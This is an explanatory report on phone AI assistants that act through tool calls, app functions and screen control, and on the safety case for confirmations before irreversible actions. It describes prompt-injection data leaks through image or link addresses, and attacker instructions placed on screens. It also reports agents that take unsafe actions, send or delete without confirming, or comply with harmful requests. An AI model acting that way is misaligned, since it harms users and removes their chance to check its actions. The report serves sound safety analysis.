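# AI assistants that act on a phone: how they differ from chatbots and what safety questions they raise

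## What these assistants are and how they work

An AI assistant on a phone is a program that takes requests in everyday speech or writing. A chatbot replies in text or speech and leaves any action to the user. Other assistants can also act on the user's device or accounts, for example by setting a reminder, renaming a file or filling a shopping cart. The technology press mostly calls these programs agents. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) explains that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent looks up the information it needs, writes the email and sends it.

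### Language models, app isolation and tool calls

Current chatbots and acting assistants both run on a language model, a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The model takes in text and produces text. Many current models also accept images or sound, but a model on its own cannot open an app or check the time.

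Android and iOS also limit what an assistant can do, because they keep each app's data separate from other apps, a practice called sandboxing. A game or a chatbot app cannot read the user's messages unless the system provides a way to do so and the user allows it. Sandboxing protects people from malicious or poorly written software, but it means that an assistant working across several apps has to either call functions that an app's developer has declared or operate the app's screen as a person would.

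An assistant turns text into action through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run one named operation, written by the model and executed by ordinary software. Along with the user's words, the model receives a list of available operations, each described in plain language. *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) examines unreleased code for the Android version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which contains what look like fragments of such descriptions. One fragment concerns resuming paused music and includes the warning that "this tool does not open an app or choose new music". That warning would be of little use to a customer, but the model needs it because it chooses between operations mostly by their descriptions.

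### One request, from speech to stored reminder

Suppose a user tells the phone, "Remind me to call the dentist when I get home." The operation names below are illustrative and products differ in detail, but the division of labour is typical.

Speech recognition comes first. In the usual design a separate model turns the sound into a line of text. The assistant's software then assembles the input for the language model: that line, the earlier part of the conversation, the date and time, and the list of operations. Say the list contains both `create_reminder` and `place_call`. The model has to get from the sentence to the right one, although the sentence contains the word "call", and it has to recognise that the trigger is a place and not an hour. Its entire output at this stage is something like this:

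```
create_reminder
  text:  "Call the dentist"
  when:  arriving
  place: "home"
```

So far nothing on the phone has changed. There are four lines of text, and ordinary software, the kind that programmers write by hand, now reads them. It checks that an operation called `create_reminder` exists and that the fields contain acceptable values. It looks up "home" on the user's own contact card, adds an entry to the reminder app's store and asks the phone's location service to watch for arrival at that address. Then it passes a result back to the model, again as text:

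```
status:   created
reminder: 4127
place:    home (18 Mill Lane)
```

The model receives this result as input and writes the sentence the user hears, perhaps "I'll remind you to call the dentist when you get home." In the evening, the location service detects that the phone has reached Mill Lane and the reminder app shows its notification, without any language model running.

The software's checks in this sequence mostly test whether a request is well formed. If the model had written `place_call` with the dentist's number, that request would also have been well formed, and the phone would have dialled unless some further check stopped it. An acting assistant therefore depends on its model's reliability at exactly one point, the choice of operation and details, and the later steps carry out that choice whether it is good or bad.

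### The agent loop

If the contact card has no home address, the software returns an error instead of a confirmation. The model can then ask the user for the address and write a second tool call once the user replies. This is a simple example of the agent loop, in which the model picks an operation, software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose what to do next. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply without another tool call.

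Longer tasks depend on this cycle. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* relays an example from Google in which the assistant reads a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the course books into a shopping cart. No programmer could write out those steps in advance, because they depend on what the syllabus lists and what the shop returns for each search. The model has to read the email before it can search for the first book, and the search results before it can choose an edition.

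When the assistant works through an app's screen, each step in the loop is very small. 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* reports that with Gemini, Google's assistant, the app runs in a virtual window on the phone, while processing in the cloud determines where to scroll, tap and type. Each tap changes the screen, and the assistant chooses its next action based on the new screen. Ordering milk and eggs can therefore take a long series of tool calls, whereas the reminder took only one.

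The parts of the loop can run on different machines. Apple's models run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers, and Apple (2026) states that the search index and "App Toolbox" its assistant uses work entirely on the device. According to Hindustan Times' *iOS 27.3 gives iPhones agentic AI powers*, the on-device models have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and Apple intends one of the larger server models for complex reasoning and tool use. Other companies run the whole loop on a rented computer in a data centre, and the user only types requests and reads results on the phone. This kind of assistant can keep working when the phone is off. App isolation hardly affects it because it reaches the user's email through the email account rather than the email app, but for the same reason it can do little with anything that exists only on the phone.

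### From voice commands to acting assistants

Phones carried out spoken commands long before they had language models of this kind. Apple introduced Siri with the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. These assistants matched a request to one of a set of commands that programmers had prepared, such as setting an alarm or sending a text. Siri could already store a reminder tied to a place, as in the dentist request, so the new part is the component that interprets the request. A request outside the prepared set, or phrased in an unexpected way, usually failed. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could discuss almost anything but could not carry out actions on the phone. Companies then slowly combined the two approaches. A 2024 copy of a Google help page describes an extension that lets Gemini set alarms and timers in the phone's clock app. Apple announced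 an overhaul of Siri in the same year, postponed it in early 2025 and released it in September 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*. Until recently, Android phones with little memory had only basic voice commands, according to Google's *The Gemini app is now available on lower-memory Android devices*. Classic Siri remains on iPhones that also offer its successor. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27.3 upgrades Siri AI in ways you may not like* reports that, in the latest test software, classic Siri responds to some requests it cannot handle by recommending the new version.

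### What people can use in December 2026

**Siri AI**, Apple's rebuilt assistant, has been available as a beta since 14 September 2026, when Apple began releasing iOS 27 (Apple, 2026). Users have to opt in, and some have to join a waitlist. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later and launched in English, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish due in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27*. Apple has not launched it in China or on iPhones in the European Union.

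Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, take account of what is on the screen, draft a message, and edit and share a set of photos. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 2 With Smarter Siri AI* reports that a broad set of actions inside Apple's own apps, including Reminders, Files, Calendar and Mail, missed the September release and appeared only in test versions of iOS 27.3. In those versions, Siri AI can create folders, rename files, set up a calendar event with invitees, or unsubscribe the user from a mailing list. The Indian Express' *Apple 27.3 updates expand Siri AI to more apps* puts the number of apps at 16 and adds that Siri AI can schedule messages to friends. Apple gave developers the third beta on 30 November and plans the public release for December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Apple, iOS 27.3 beta 3'ü yayınladı*. Until then,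 iPhone owners outside the test programme have an assistant that is considerably better at finding information and drafting text than at changing things.

Even with the update, Siri AI will not shop or pay on its own, Hindustan Times reports. The test versions limit daily use of Apple Intelligence, Apple's wider set of AI features, on each device. According to Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3*, raising the limit requires a paid iCloud+ plan with at least 200 GB of storage.

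**Gemini on Android.** Google gave its assistant more ability to run errands, and did so earlier. Its screen automation, in which Gemini operates an app by tapping and typing, reached Samsung's Galaxy S26 and then Google's Pixel 10 in March 2026. The supported apps then included Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks (9to5Google, 2026). Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini works in the background in a virtual phone environment, and that the user completes the final step, such as placing the order. At the Galaxy S26 launch, free users could make five requests a day, and subscribers to the most expensive plan could make 120.

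The range of apps has grown since, though by less than the headline figure of 134 suggests. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Task Automation arriva a 134 app, da Uber a Excel* found 114 apps listed in the stable version of Android's code and another 20 in builds for developers, up from six at the start. Not every listed app is fully supported. Microsoft's Word and Outlook are listed, but Gemini cannot edit documents or manage email in them through automation.

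Google now markets this automation as part of Gemini Intelligence, a suite that also includes features such as custom home-screen widgets. On 10 November, Thirumalai (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence*, announced that the suite was expanding to more devices, including the Pixel 10 and Motorola's Signature 27. In June, Google offered the automation only in the United States and South Korea. Kumari's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* reports that it is now expanding to India, the United Kingdom and Japan. It is still unavailable in the European Union, according to TecnoAndroid. The November update also lets some Android 17 phones change settings on request, for example to silence notifications but allow important calls. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tried the November release early on for groceries, food orders and rides,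 and found the experience imperfect but "quite futuristic".

Two other Google tools work without step-by-step requests. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026) describes Gemini Spark as an always-on cloud service that takes over tasks in Gmail, Calendar, Google Docs and some outside services. Gemini Proactive Assistance is more closely integrated with the phone. It reads notifications and emails to anticipate what users need, for instance by showing a concert ticket when they arrive at the venue. On 18 November, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that users could now have Gemini shop, call businesses and manage their day without paying.

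**Agents from other companies.** Claude Duet, from the AI company Anthropic, runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. It monitors connected services such as Gmail and Slack, prepares daily briefings and tracks invoices. Grush found that it could enter a destination in Google Maps but could not control the phone's system settings, and that some sites, including Amazon, do not support it. Claude Duet comes with subscriptions from about $20 a month, and new users have to wait for an invitation. Meta Muse, from the owner of Facebook, also runs on a virtual machine and carries out tasks the user assigns.

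Users usually interact with Instinct through a messaging app such as WhatsApp instead of a separate interface, and what it can access depends on the accounts they connect. Over a month, Bhatia had it track flight prices, contact airlines about missing loyalty points, collect insurance quotes and summarise a Gmail inbox every morning. These tasks involve correspondence and research, and have little to do with the phone itself.

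Android users can already make ChatGPT their default assistant, but in that role it only holds conversations. OpenAI also has an always-on agent called Dots, which carries out tasks while the app is closed. The code that Mehta and AssembleDebug examined in November 2026 contains requests for permission to place calls, read and send text messages, control music and read the screen, along with a setting that would make a Dot the phone's assistant. The code does not show how much of the phone a Dot could reach. OpenAI has released none of these controls, and features at this stage of development sometimes never ship.

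## What separates acting from answering

Companies sell most of these products as agents, a word without a settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A research assistant that reads forty web pages and writes a summary arguably meets both definitions without changing anything that belongs to the user. For safety on a phone, it is more useful to ask what the assistant can change and in whose name it acts.

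In this report, an assistant acts when its language model chooses an operation, software runs it on the user's authority, and this changes something outside the conversation. People also associate agents with long chains of steps, access to private data and work that continues while the user is away. Those features make acting riskier, but an assistant can act without any of them.

### Which features are necessary

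An assistant acts only when what it does has a side effect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) contrasts a tool that adds two numbers, which has no side effect, with a coding agent that writes a file and commits it to a repository. Some operations fall between these two, and Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort operations into four kinds in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They built a simulated office and shop in which every tool is labelled with its kind of effect, and each kind has a rule of conduct.

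| Kind | Effect | Examples | Rule for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result and touches nothing | Working out the date of "next Friday" | Skip it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at data and changes nothing | Listing emails, searching for products | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the user can correct later | Moving a calendar event, adding an item to a cart | Read the current state first |
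| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email, placing an order | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

Write and destructive operations are the ones that change something. Kovalenko and Redchych separate them by consequence rather than mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but they class it as destructive because the recipients have read it. By that reasoning, the same operation can be write or destructive depending on its details. A calendar event that concerns only the user is easy to correct, but one with invitees reaches other people. The test versions of Siri AI can create both kinds.

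The change also has to happen on the user's authority. A chatbot can create and delete files on a rented computer without affecting anyone's affairs, but whoever receives a message from the user's own number will take it as coming from the user. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and for 21 of them found no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI. The recipient may therefore not know that a model wrote the message. People are still responsible for what the agent does. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) compare the people and companies behind such a system to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

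To count as acting, an assistant's model must choose what to do, but one choice is enough. The dentist reminder took a single tool call, and a single call can also send the wrong text to the wrong person. The index by Staufer and colleagues admits only products that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, have write access to a computer and can choose their tools. Those criteria are sensible for picking out highly capable products, but they would exclude many assistants that can do damage. A longer chain of steps leaves more decisions between the request and the result to the model. Chan and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the user states a goal and leaves open how to reach it. A person compiling a literature review with a search engine decides which papers to open, while a more agentic system takes the topic and makes those decisions itself, so the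 person can foresee less of what it will do.

Acting does not require access to private data either. An assistant that switches on the torch is acting, though it reads nothing personal, while a chatbot that reads the user's entire inbox and only summarises it is still answering. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents, separates reading data from acting by sorting tools into perception, reasoning and action. Access to private data increases the risk because the assistant could leak the data, and because accounts that hold such data usually allow serious changes as well.

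An assistant that works while the user is away can't ask them questions. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) includes this situation in its tests. In some sessions, the agent has a tool for messaging a simulated user. In others, the user is offline and the tool is missing, so the agent keeps calling operations until it ends the session or hits a limit. If the request was ambiguous, the agent has to guess or leave the job undone.

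### Older definitions and levels of autonomy

The argument over the word "agent" is much older than language models. Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, describes autonomous agents as systems that try to satisfy time-dependent goals in a dynamic, unpredictable environment. Her 1995 definition adds that they sense and act autonomously, and by doing so achieve the goals their designers intended. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, quote that definition and remark that it might still include a payroll program. They instead define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later.

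A thermostat passes this test, as Franklin and Graesser admit, because its heating changes the temperature it measures next. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until called again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as a person types might pass.

The definition gives odd results for phones. A thermostat is an agent, but an assistant that stores one reminder and stops probably isn't, because it is much like the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser wanted to define the broadest class of things that act, and expected borderline cases to be difficult. They also noted a second everyday meaning of "agent", one who acts in place of another with permission, but set it aside because the first meaning is more basic. The second meaning is more useful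 for phone assistants because it distinguishes an assistant that has permission to write to the user's employer from a thermostat, which has no such permission.

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) gives a shorter definition from software practice: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. He settled on it after collecting 211 rival definitions on Twitter. It describes the agent loop well, but it also covers loops that only search and read.

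Another approach drops the yes-or-no question and grades how much a system does without a person. Such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating machines under the sea, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, and the best-known one today covers driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and vary only the user's part:

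- **Operator:** the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search queries.
- **Collaborator:** the two share the plan and the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way.
- **Approver:** the agent comes back only when something blocks it, such as a login page or a consequential step that needs a signature.
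- **Observer:** the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

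The levels describe how involved the user is, not what the tools can change, so a level alone doesn't show how dangerous an assistant is. An observer-level agent that writes research reports in a closed environment may never affect anything belonging to the user. An assistant that texts a dictated message on command is at the operator level, yet that text is as final as any other. Judging an assistant therefore requires knowing both what kinds of change its tools can make and when a person has a say in its actions.

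### Hard cases

A chatbot that drafts an email for the user to send is answering, even if it read half the inbox to write the draft. It has produced text, and nothing has left the phone. If it saves the draft in the mail app, it has performed a write operation, though a very mild one, since the recipient sees nothing until the user presses send.

Web search is less clear-cut because requesting a page to read also sends information to the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the full address of each request, and that an attacker can try to trick a model into requesting an address that contains private data, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. The request may happen in the background, when the software loads an image or previews a link. Even a plain chat reply could once leak data this way.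 Willison (2023) described how ChatGPT could write a reference to an image on an outside server and put data from the conversation in the image's address. The chat window sent that data to the server when it loaded the image.

Sending private words to an outside server is an action under the working definition, and nobody can take the words back once the server has them. OpenAI's safeguards are consistent with this view. ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that an independent index has already recorded on the public web, and otherwise tries another site or shows a warning. OpenAI also checks searches in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. If a search would pass on information from the conversation, the user sees that information and has to confirm, or the software blocks the search. Most searches disclose little, so it would be pedantic to call every chatbot with a search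 box an acting assistant. But a search can disclose private information, and this is easy to overlook because searching looks harmless.

Early Siri setting a timer is the opposite case. It made a real change to the user's phone on the user's authority, but no language model chose that change, so Siri was not an acting assistant in the sense defined here. When it misheard, the worst it could do was run a different command from a list Apple had written.

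Suppose a user sets up a fixed automation that texts their partner whenever the phone leaves the office. The rule has a side effect, reads private location data, runs unattended, uses the user's authority and can even involve several steps. But it has no model that chooses what to do, so the user could read the entire rule before switching it on. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about factory robots, which they do not regard as having agency because the robots, though highly autonomous, are confined to the factory and the intended product.

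Some assistants fill a shopping cart and leave the user to place the order, as Gemini does in Android apps. Kovalenko and Redchych class adding to a cart as a write operation and placing an order as a destructive one. An assistant that stops at the cart has acted, but only in a way the user can correct, and the user still decides whether to pay. This is a good place to divide the work, but the earlier steps still matter. If the assistant adds an item twice, a user who places the order without reading the list will pay for both.

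The same app can answer one question, search the web for the next and then place an order. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's 2025 tool for operating websites, used a single chat interface for everything from passive question-answering to autonomous actions on the web. They warn that users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real-world change. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to type a prompt at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go. It therefore makes sense to write safety rules for individual operations, since users cannot tell from a label such as "chatbot" or "agent" whether their next request will send something.

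A model that behaves well as a chatbot may not behave well with tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, citing several studies, that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots.

### Why acting needs safeguards that answering does not

The safety argument has three premises and a conclusion:

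1. A person who receives an answer can check it before anything happens because of it.
2. When an assistant acts, the change happens without that check.
3. Nobody can undo some of these changes.
4. So, for those actions, safeguards have to work before the action.

Staufer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from computer security. A chatbot that writes malicious code causes harm when a person runs it, while an agent can break into a website directly. Chan and colleagues use the term "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system affects the world without a human in between.

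People often don't check a chatbot's answers, and this is the most damaging objection to the argument. Self-reports vary a great deal with the question asked. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said that they always verify factual content, and only 8.5% that they rarely verify anything. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted a model's output without checking it. Observed behaviour is closer to the second result. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often users of several chatbots opened the references under an answer. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, whose users still hovered over references at a rate of only about 22% and clicked at about 12%. Clicks miss some checking, because people also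 look things up elsewhere. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with high trust in a chatbot either skipped the check or asked the same chatbot whether it had been right.

Answers can also affect the world without any tool call. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), giving randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot reduced prescriptions in categories where overuse is well documented and increased diagnostic testing. It is uncertain whether these changes were good for the patients. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such influence when participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donated much the same in all three conditions.

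However, the first premise concerns the opportunity to check advice, whether or not people use it. The patients' prescriptions still went through a doctor, and any reader of bad advice can wait, ask someone or do nothing. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high stakes prompt them to double-check, which suggests that some people use the opportunity when it matters, though well under half. The objection does weaken the argument, because for a user who follows every suggestion at once, an assistant that acts is only slightly riskier than one that advises. For everyone else, an assistant that acts removes a check that they sometimes use.

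Asking the user to confirm an action can restore the check if the request shows what is about to happen and the user reads it. This supports the conclusion, because a confirmation is itself a safeguard that works before the action. The dispute is over how much of the original check it restores. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by inattentive users, and OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through them. How well confirmation works in practice has to be tested by experiment. The form of the request also matters. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent at the consultant level might ask the user what a report should look like, while one at the approver level has already picked a format and asks only for approval.

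An assistant may also fail to ask for confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych instruct models in plain words to confirm before any irreversible action, but in one set of tests the small open model they started from still made 94 deletions and sends without asking. To count these, they had to compare each tool call with the tool's declared effect, which suggests that ordinary software should trigger the request and the decision should not be left to the model. At the end of 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, two of the five browser agents in their index gave users no way to be involved once a task had begun, even to confirm an action.

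A narrow set of actions may well be safer than open-ended advice. An assistant that can only set timers will do less harm than a chatbot that people ask about doses of medicine, and according to *How are AI agents used?*, a large range of possible actions is not in itself a harm. The argument that acting is more dangerous than answering compares two ways of handling the same matter, so it does not show that every acting assistant is more dangerous than every chatbot. For example, an assistant that orders medicine based on advice about a dose is more dangerous than the advice alone. Restricting an assistant to timers is also a safeguard, one that the developer puts in place before the user makes any request.

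Assistants are hard to keep narrow, though, as the growing list of apps that Gemini can operate shows. Actions that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination, according to the same study. For example, an assistant that can read a bank balance and send texts can text the balance to the wrong person.

The third premise limits the conclusion's scope. Many phone operations are easy to reverse, and a mistaken folder name hardly justifies a warning beforehand if the user can find and fix it later. Browser agents in the index roughly followed this reasoning, asking for approval only at steps such as logging in and paying. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that models choose badly often enough to matter. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 test with imitation mail, calendar and document services, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33% of runs. Because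 the test used imitation services, the rate for current products on customers' phones may be quite different. Even a much lower rate would be serious for payments and messages, because people send so many of them.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns grow with autonomy, because people set guardrails within a limited scope and the agent can create processes outside it. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions, such as material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, or a closed environment where mistakes cannot reach the outside world. The closed-environment exception would not apply to a phone with the user's messages, contacts and bank card on it.

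## How an assistant reaches apps, files and outside services

An assistant that acts on a phone can change only what its tools can reach. It can call operations that an app's developer has declared (app functions) or operate the app's screen (screen control). For email, documents and other data on a company's servers, it can use a connector, which links it to the user's account without going through the phone. The method it uses affects how much private data it sees along the way and how precisely software can limit its actions.

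### App functions on the iPhone

Developers use Apple's App Intents framework to declare each action in an app as an app intent and each kind of content as an app entity. In an example from Apple's documentation, a music app defines entities for its songs and albums and an intent that plays them. When the developer builds the app, the compiler generates a description of these actions for Siri and other parts of the system. A widget, a hardware button and a spoken request can then start the same intent.

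The intent runs the app's own code, using the account the user has already signed in to. Siri passes it the details of the request and needs no password. If a detail is missing, the intent can prompt the user for it while running. Apple demonstrates this with an audio app that prompts the user to name a new timer because another one is already running.

The model also has to recognise which requests call for which intent. With App Shortcuts, an older feature, the developer writes fixed phrases that trigger an action. iOS 27 adds app schemas, Apple's templates for common actions, such as sending a message, and common types of content, such as a book with a title and author. Apple's engineers said at a developer Q&A in June 2026 that Apple provides the sample phrases for each schema and trains the model on them. A developer who adopts a schema therefore writes less code, and users can make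 requests in their own words.

An app doesn't have to match a schema completely. One developer at the session had a time-tracking app that only partly fitted the timer and calendar schemas, and the engineers advised adopting the parts that matched. Shops and food services can use a more general schema for search. If a user asks Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app, Siri opens that app's own search. The search schema doesn't let Siri buy anything, so the user completes the order by hand.

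Siri also has to find the content that an action concerns. Apps can add their entities to the semantic index of Spotlight, the iPhone's search system, which finds content by meaning as well as by exact words. Only the system can search this index across apps. An app that runs its own language model can retrieve only what it added, not what other apps added, even those from the same developer. Developers can also label what is on the screen so that Siri can work out what the user means by "this", such as a particular message in Apple's sample messaging app. For photos and other files, developers specify which formats their apps export and accept. A photo attached to a message can then move into a photo app without either app gaining access to the other's storage.

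Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the system orchestrator as a layer that coordinates data flowing among the semantic index, onscreen information and the tools that carry out actions inside apps. In the design that Apple (2026) announced in June, the orchestrator finds content in the Spotlight index and actions in the on-device App Toolbox. If a user asks Siri to find a hotel's address in an email and send it to a friend through another company's chat app, the orchestrator can find the email and give the chat app only the address and the recipient. The chat app can't search the user's mail. It also can't call the mail app's intents, because Apple gives apps no way to call one another's intents directly. Only the system can combine intents from different apps, through Siri or through Shortcuts, where the user assembles the steps.

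Siri may pass on less than the user said. Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS*, which covers an older framework, gives the example of a request to pay "my mother" ten dollars through a payment app. If the user has not given that app access to contacts, the app receives only the literal words "my mother" and has to find out who she is some other way.

The weakness of app functions is that each developer has to build them. 9to5Mac found that Siri, in a summer test version of iOS 27, could fetch an electric car's remaining charge after asking permission to access the app. This worked with Ford's app and with Tessie, an independent app for Tesla cars, but apparently not with Tesla's own app.

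### Why Apple fixes its schemas in advance

At the June session, a developer asked why Apple had chosen "hard-coded schemas". ChatGPT and Claude take a more dynamic approach, in which developers describe a skill in ordinary text and the model works out how to use it. The developer suggested that this approach would be more flexible and solve many of the problems other participants had raised.

Apple's engineers defended the schemas as good for consistency, privacy and security. Someone who learns to send messages with Siri in one app can expect the same behaviour in every app that adopts the messaging schema. Apple can also add support for a new language centrally, without each developer writing new phrases. Because a schema specifies what an action does, the system can ask for confirmation before Siri sends money. It might let Siri delete a calendar event that belongs only to the user, but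 ask first if the event is shared with other people.

The security argument is the most convincing of these. Software can attach a rule to an action only if it can identify what the action does, and with a text description, that depends on how the developer worded it and how the model interprets it. The privacy argument is weaker, because the protections the engineers described, such as closing the index to other apps, would work just as well without templates. Fixed templates also exclude apps Apple didn't plan for. Another developer at the session pointed out that there was no schema for finance. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that the documentation was "ambiguous and at times contradictory" about whether Siri AI would work with custom intents at all.

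Apple relaxed the restriction five months later, on 3 November, with a developer preview in which any app can offer its own content and actions to Siri AI through App Intents. ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026) lists checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order among the possible requests. According to Infobae's *Apple permitirá usar Siri AI con la voz de otras aplicaciones* (2026), Siri AI can now show any item in the semantic index, even one that fits no predefined format. Developers can also write skills, which let Siri AI combine several actions in response to one request. Skills provide part of what the developer in June wanted, but the actions they combine still come from App Intents.

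iPhone owners can't use any of this yet. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, reports that developers can test their work internally now and submit it to the App Store in spring. Apple has promised further details on terms and policies, Infobae adds, and these will matter most for purchases. Placing an order is one of Apple's examples, which is compatible with the reported ban on automated shopping and payments only if the user has to approve every purchase. The system can demand a confirmation when it rates an action as risky, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, another forum thread, but for a custom action it has no template written by Apple to go by.

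### AppFunctions and Connected Apps on Android

Android's counterpart to App Intents is AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16. A developer marks a function in the app's code and describes in plain language what it does and which details it needs. Android indexes the functions that installed apps declare, and an assistant with a special permission can search the index and call a function. The app then runs the function on the phone, without having to be open on the screen, and returns a structured result, as the reminder app did in the dentist example.

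Connected Apps link Gemini to particular apps and services. Some act on the phone itself, such as by setting an alarm in the clock app, while others work through an online account such as Gmail. Users can switch them on and off separately from screen automation. Google warns that Gemini can share information from the chat with a connected app.

Gemini uses a connected app when one can do the task, and screen automation only when none can. If a suitable app is available but not yet connected, Gemini offers to connect it. Google says screen automation doesn't work at all on apps that are available as Connected Apps. This makes Gemini use the more structured method, but it can leave gaps in what Gemini can do. For example, if a connected app can search for a playlist but not rename one, Gemini presumably can't open the app and rename the playlist by tapping.

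### Screen control and the virtual window

Screen control lets an assistant operate almost any app through taps, scrolls and typing, without any work by the app's developer. The model receives an image of the screen, the list of labelled buttons and text fields that the operating system maintains for screen readers, or both. The agent loop then proceeds one tap, scroll or typed word at a time, and the model receives an updated view of the screen after each.

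The virtual window in which Gemini does this is also a safety measure. According to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), it gives Gemini access to only a limited set of apps and not to the rest of the device. The user can keep using the phone in the meantime, open a live view of the window, or take over. The window protects the phone's other apps but does much less to limit what happens inside the app Gemini has opened, because all the buttons the user could press are there.

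Google also offers Gemini Agent, which works through tasks in a live web browser, while screen automation works only in supported Android apps.

### Booking a ride by both routes

Booking a ride to the airport shows the difference. Suppose first that the ride company has declared two functions, `get_quotes` and `book_ride`. The names and prices in this example are invented.

1. The model calls `get_quotes` with the user's location as the pickup point and the airport as the destination.
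2. The app asks the company's servers and returns two offers: a standard car for $38 in four minutes, and a large one for $55 in nine.
3. The assistant tells the user the prices and asks which car to book.
4. The user chooses the standard car, and the model calls `book_ride` with the reference number of that offer.
5. The app books the car, charges the card it has on file and returns the driver's name and arrival time.

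The assistant sees two short pieces of text, neither of which contains the card number or the user's earlier trips. The ride company learns the pickup point and the destination, but doesn't see the email where the assistant may have found the flight time. The app keeps the authority to pay and uses it only when something calls `book_ride`.

Now suppose the company has declared nothing, so Gemini has to use the screen. The outline follows Google's description of the feature, but the screen contents are again invented.

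1. Gemini finds that no connected app can book the ride. It may ask for details, and then it prepares an action plan, which the user may have to review.
2. It opens the ride app in the virtual window. The first screen has a map, a box labelled "Where to?", buttons for the user's home and workplace, and a discount offer.
3. The model taps the box and types "airport". The next screen lists two terminals and an airport hotel.
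4. It chooses a terminal and gets a list of cars with prices. The app has already selected the most expensive one.
5. It selects the standard car and stops at the button that books the ride.
6. Gemini notifies the user, who checks the details and confirms the booking.

By this route the model has read the user's home address and workplace, although the task needed neither. That information may leave the phone, because the processing happens in the cloud. The model has also read whatever other people put on the screen, which can include instructions from an attacker. Gemini has more authority this way, since a tap in the virtual window works like a tap by the user. It could have changed the saved home address as easily as it chose a terminal, unless Google's restrictions stopped it.

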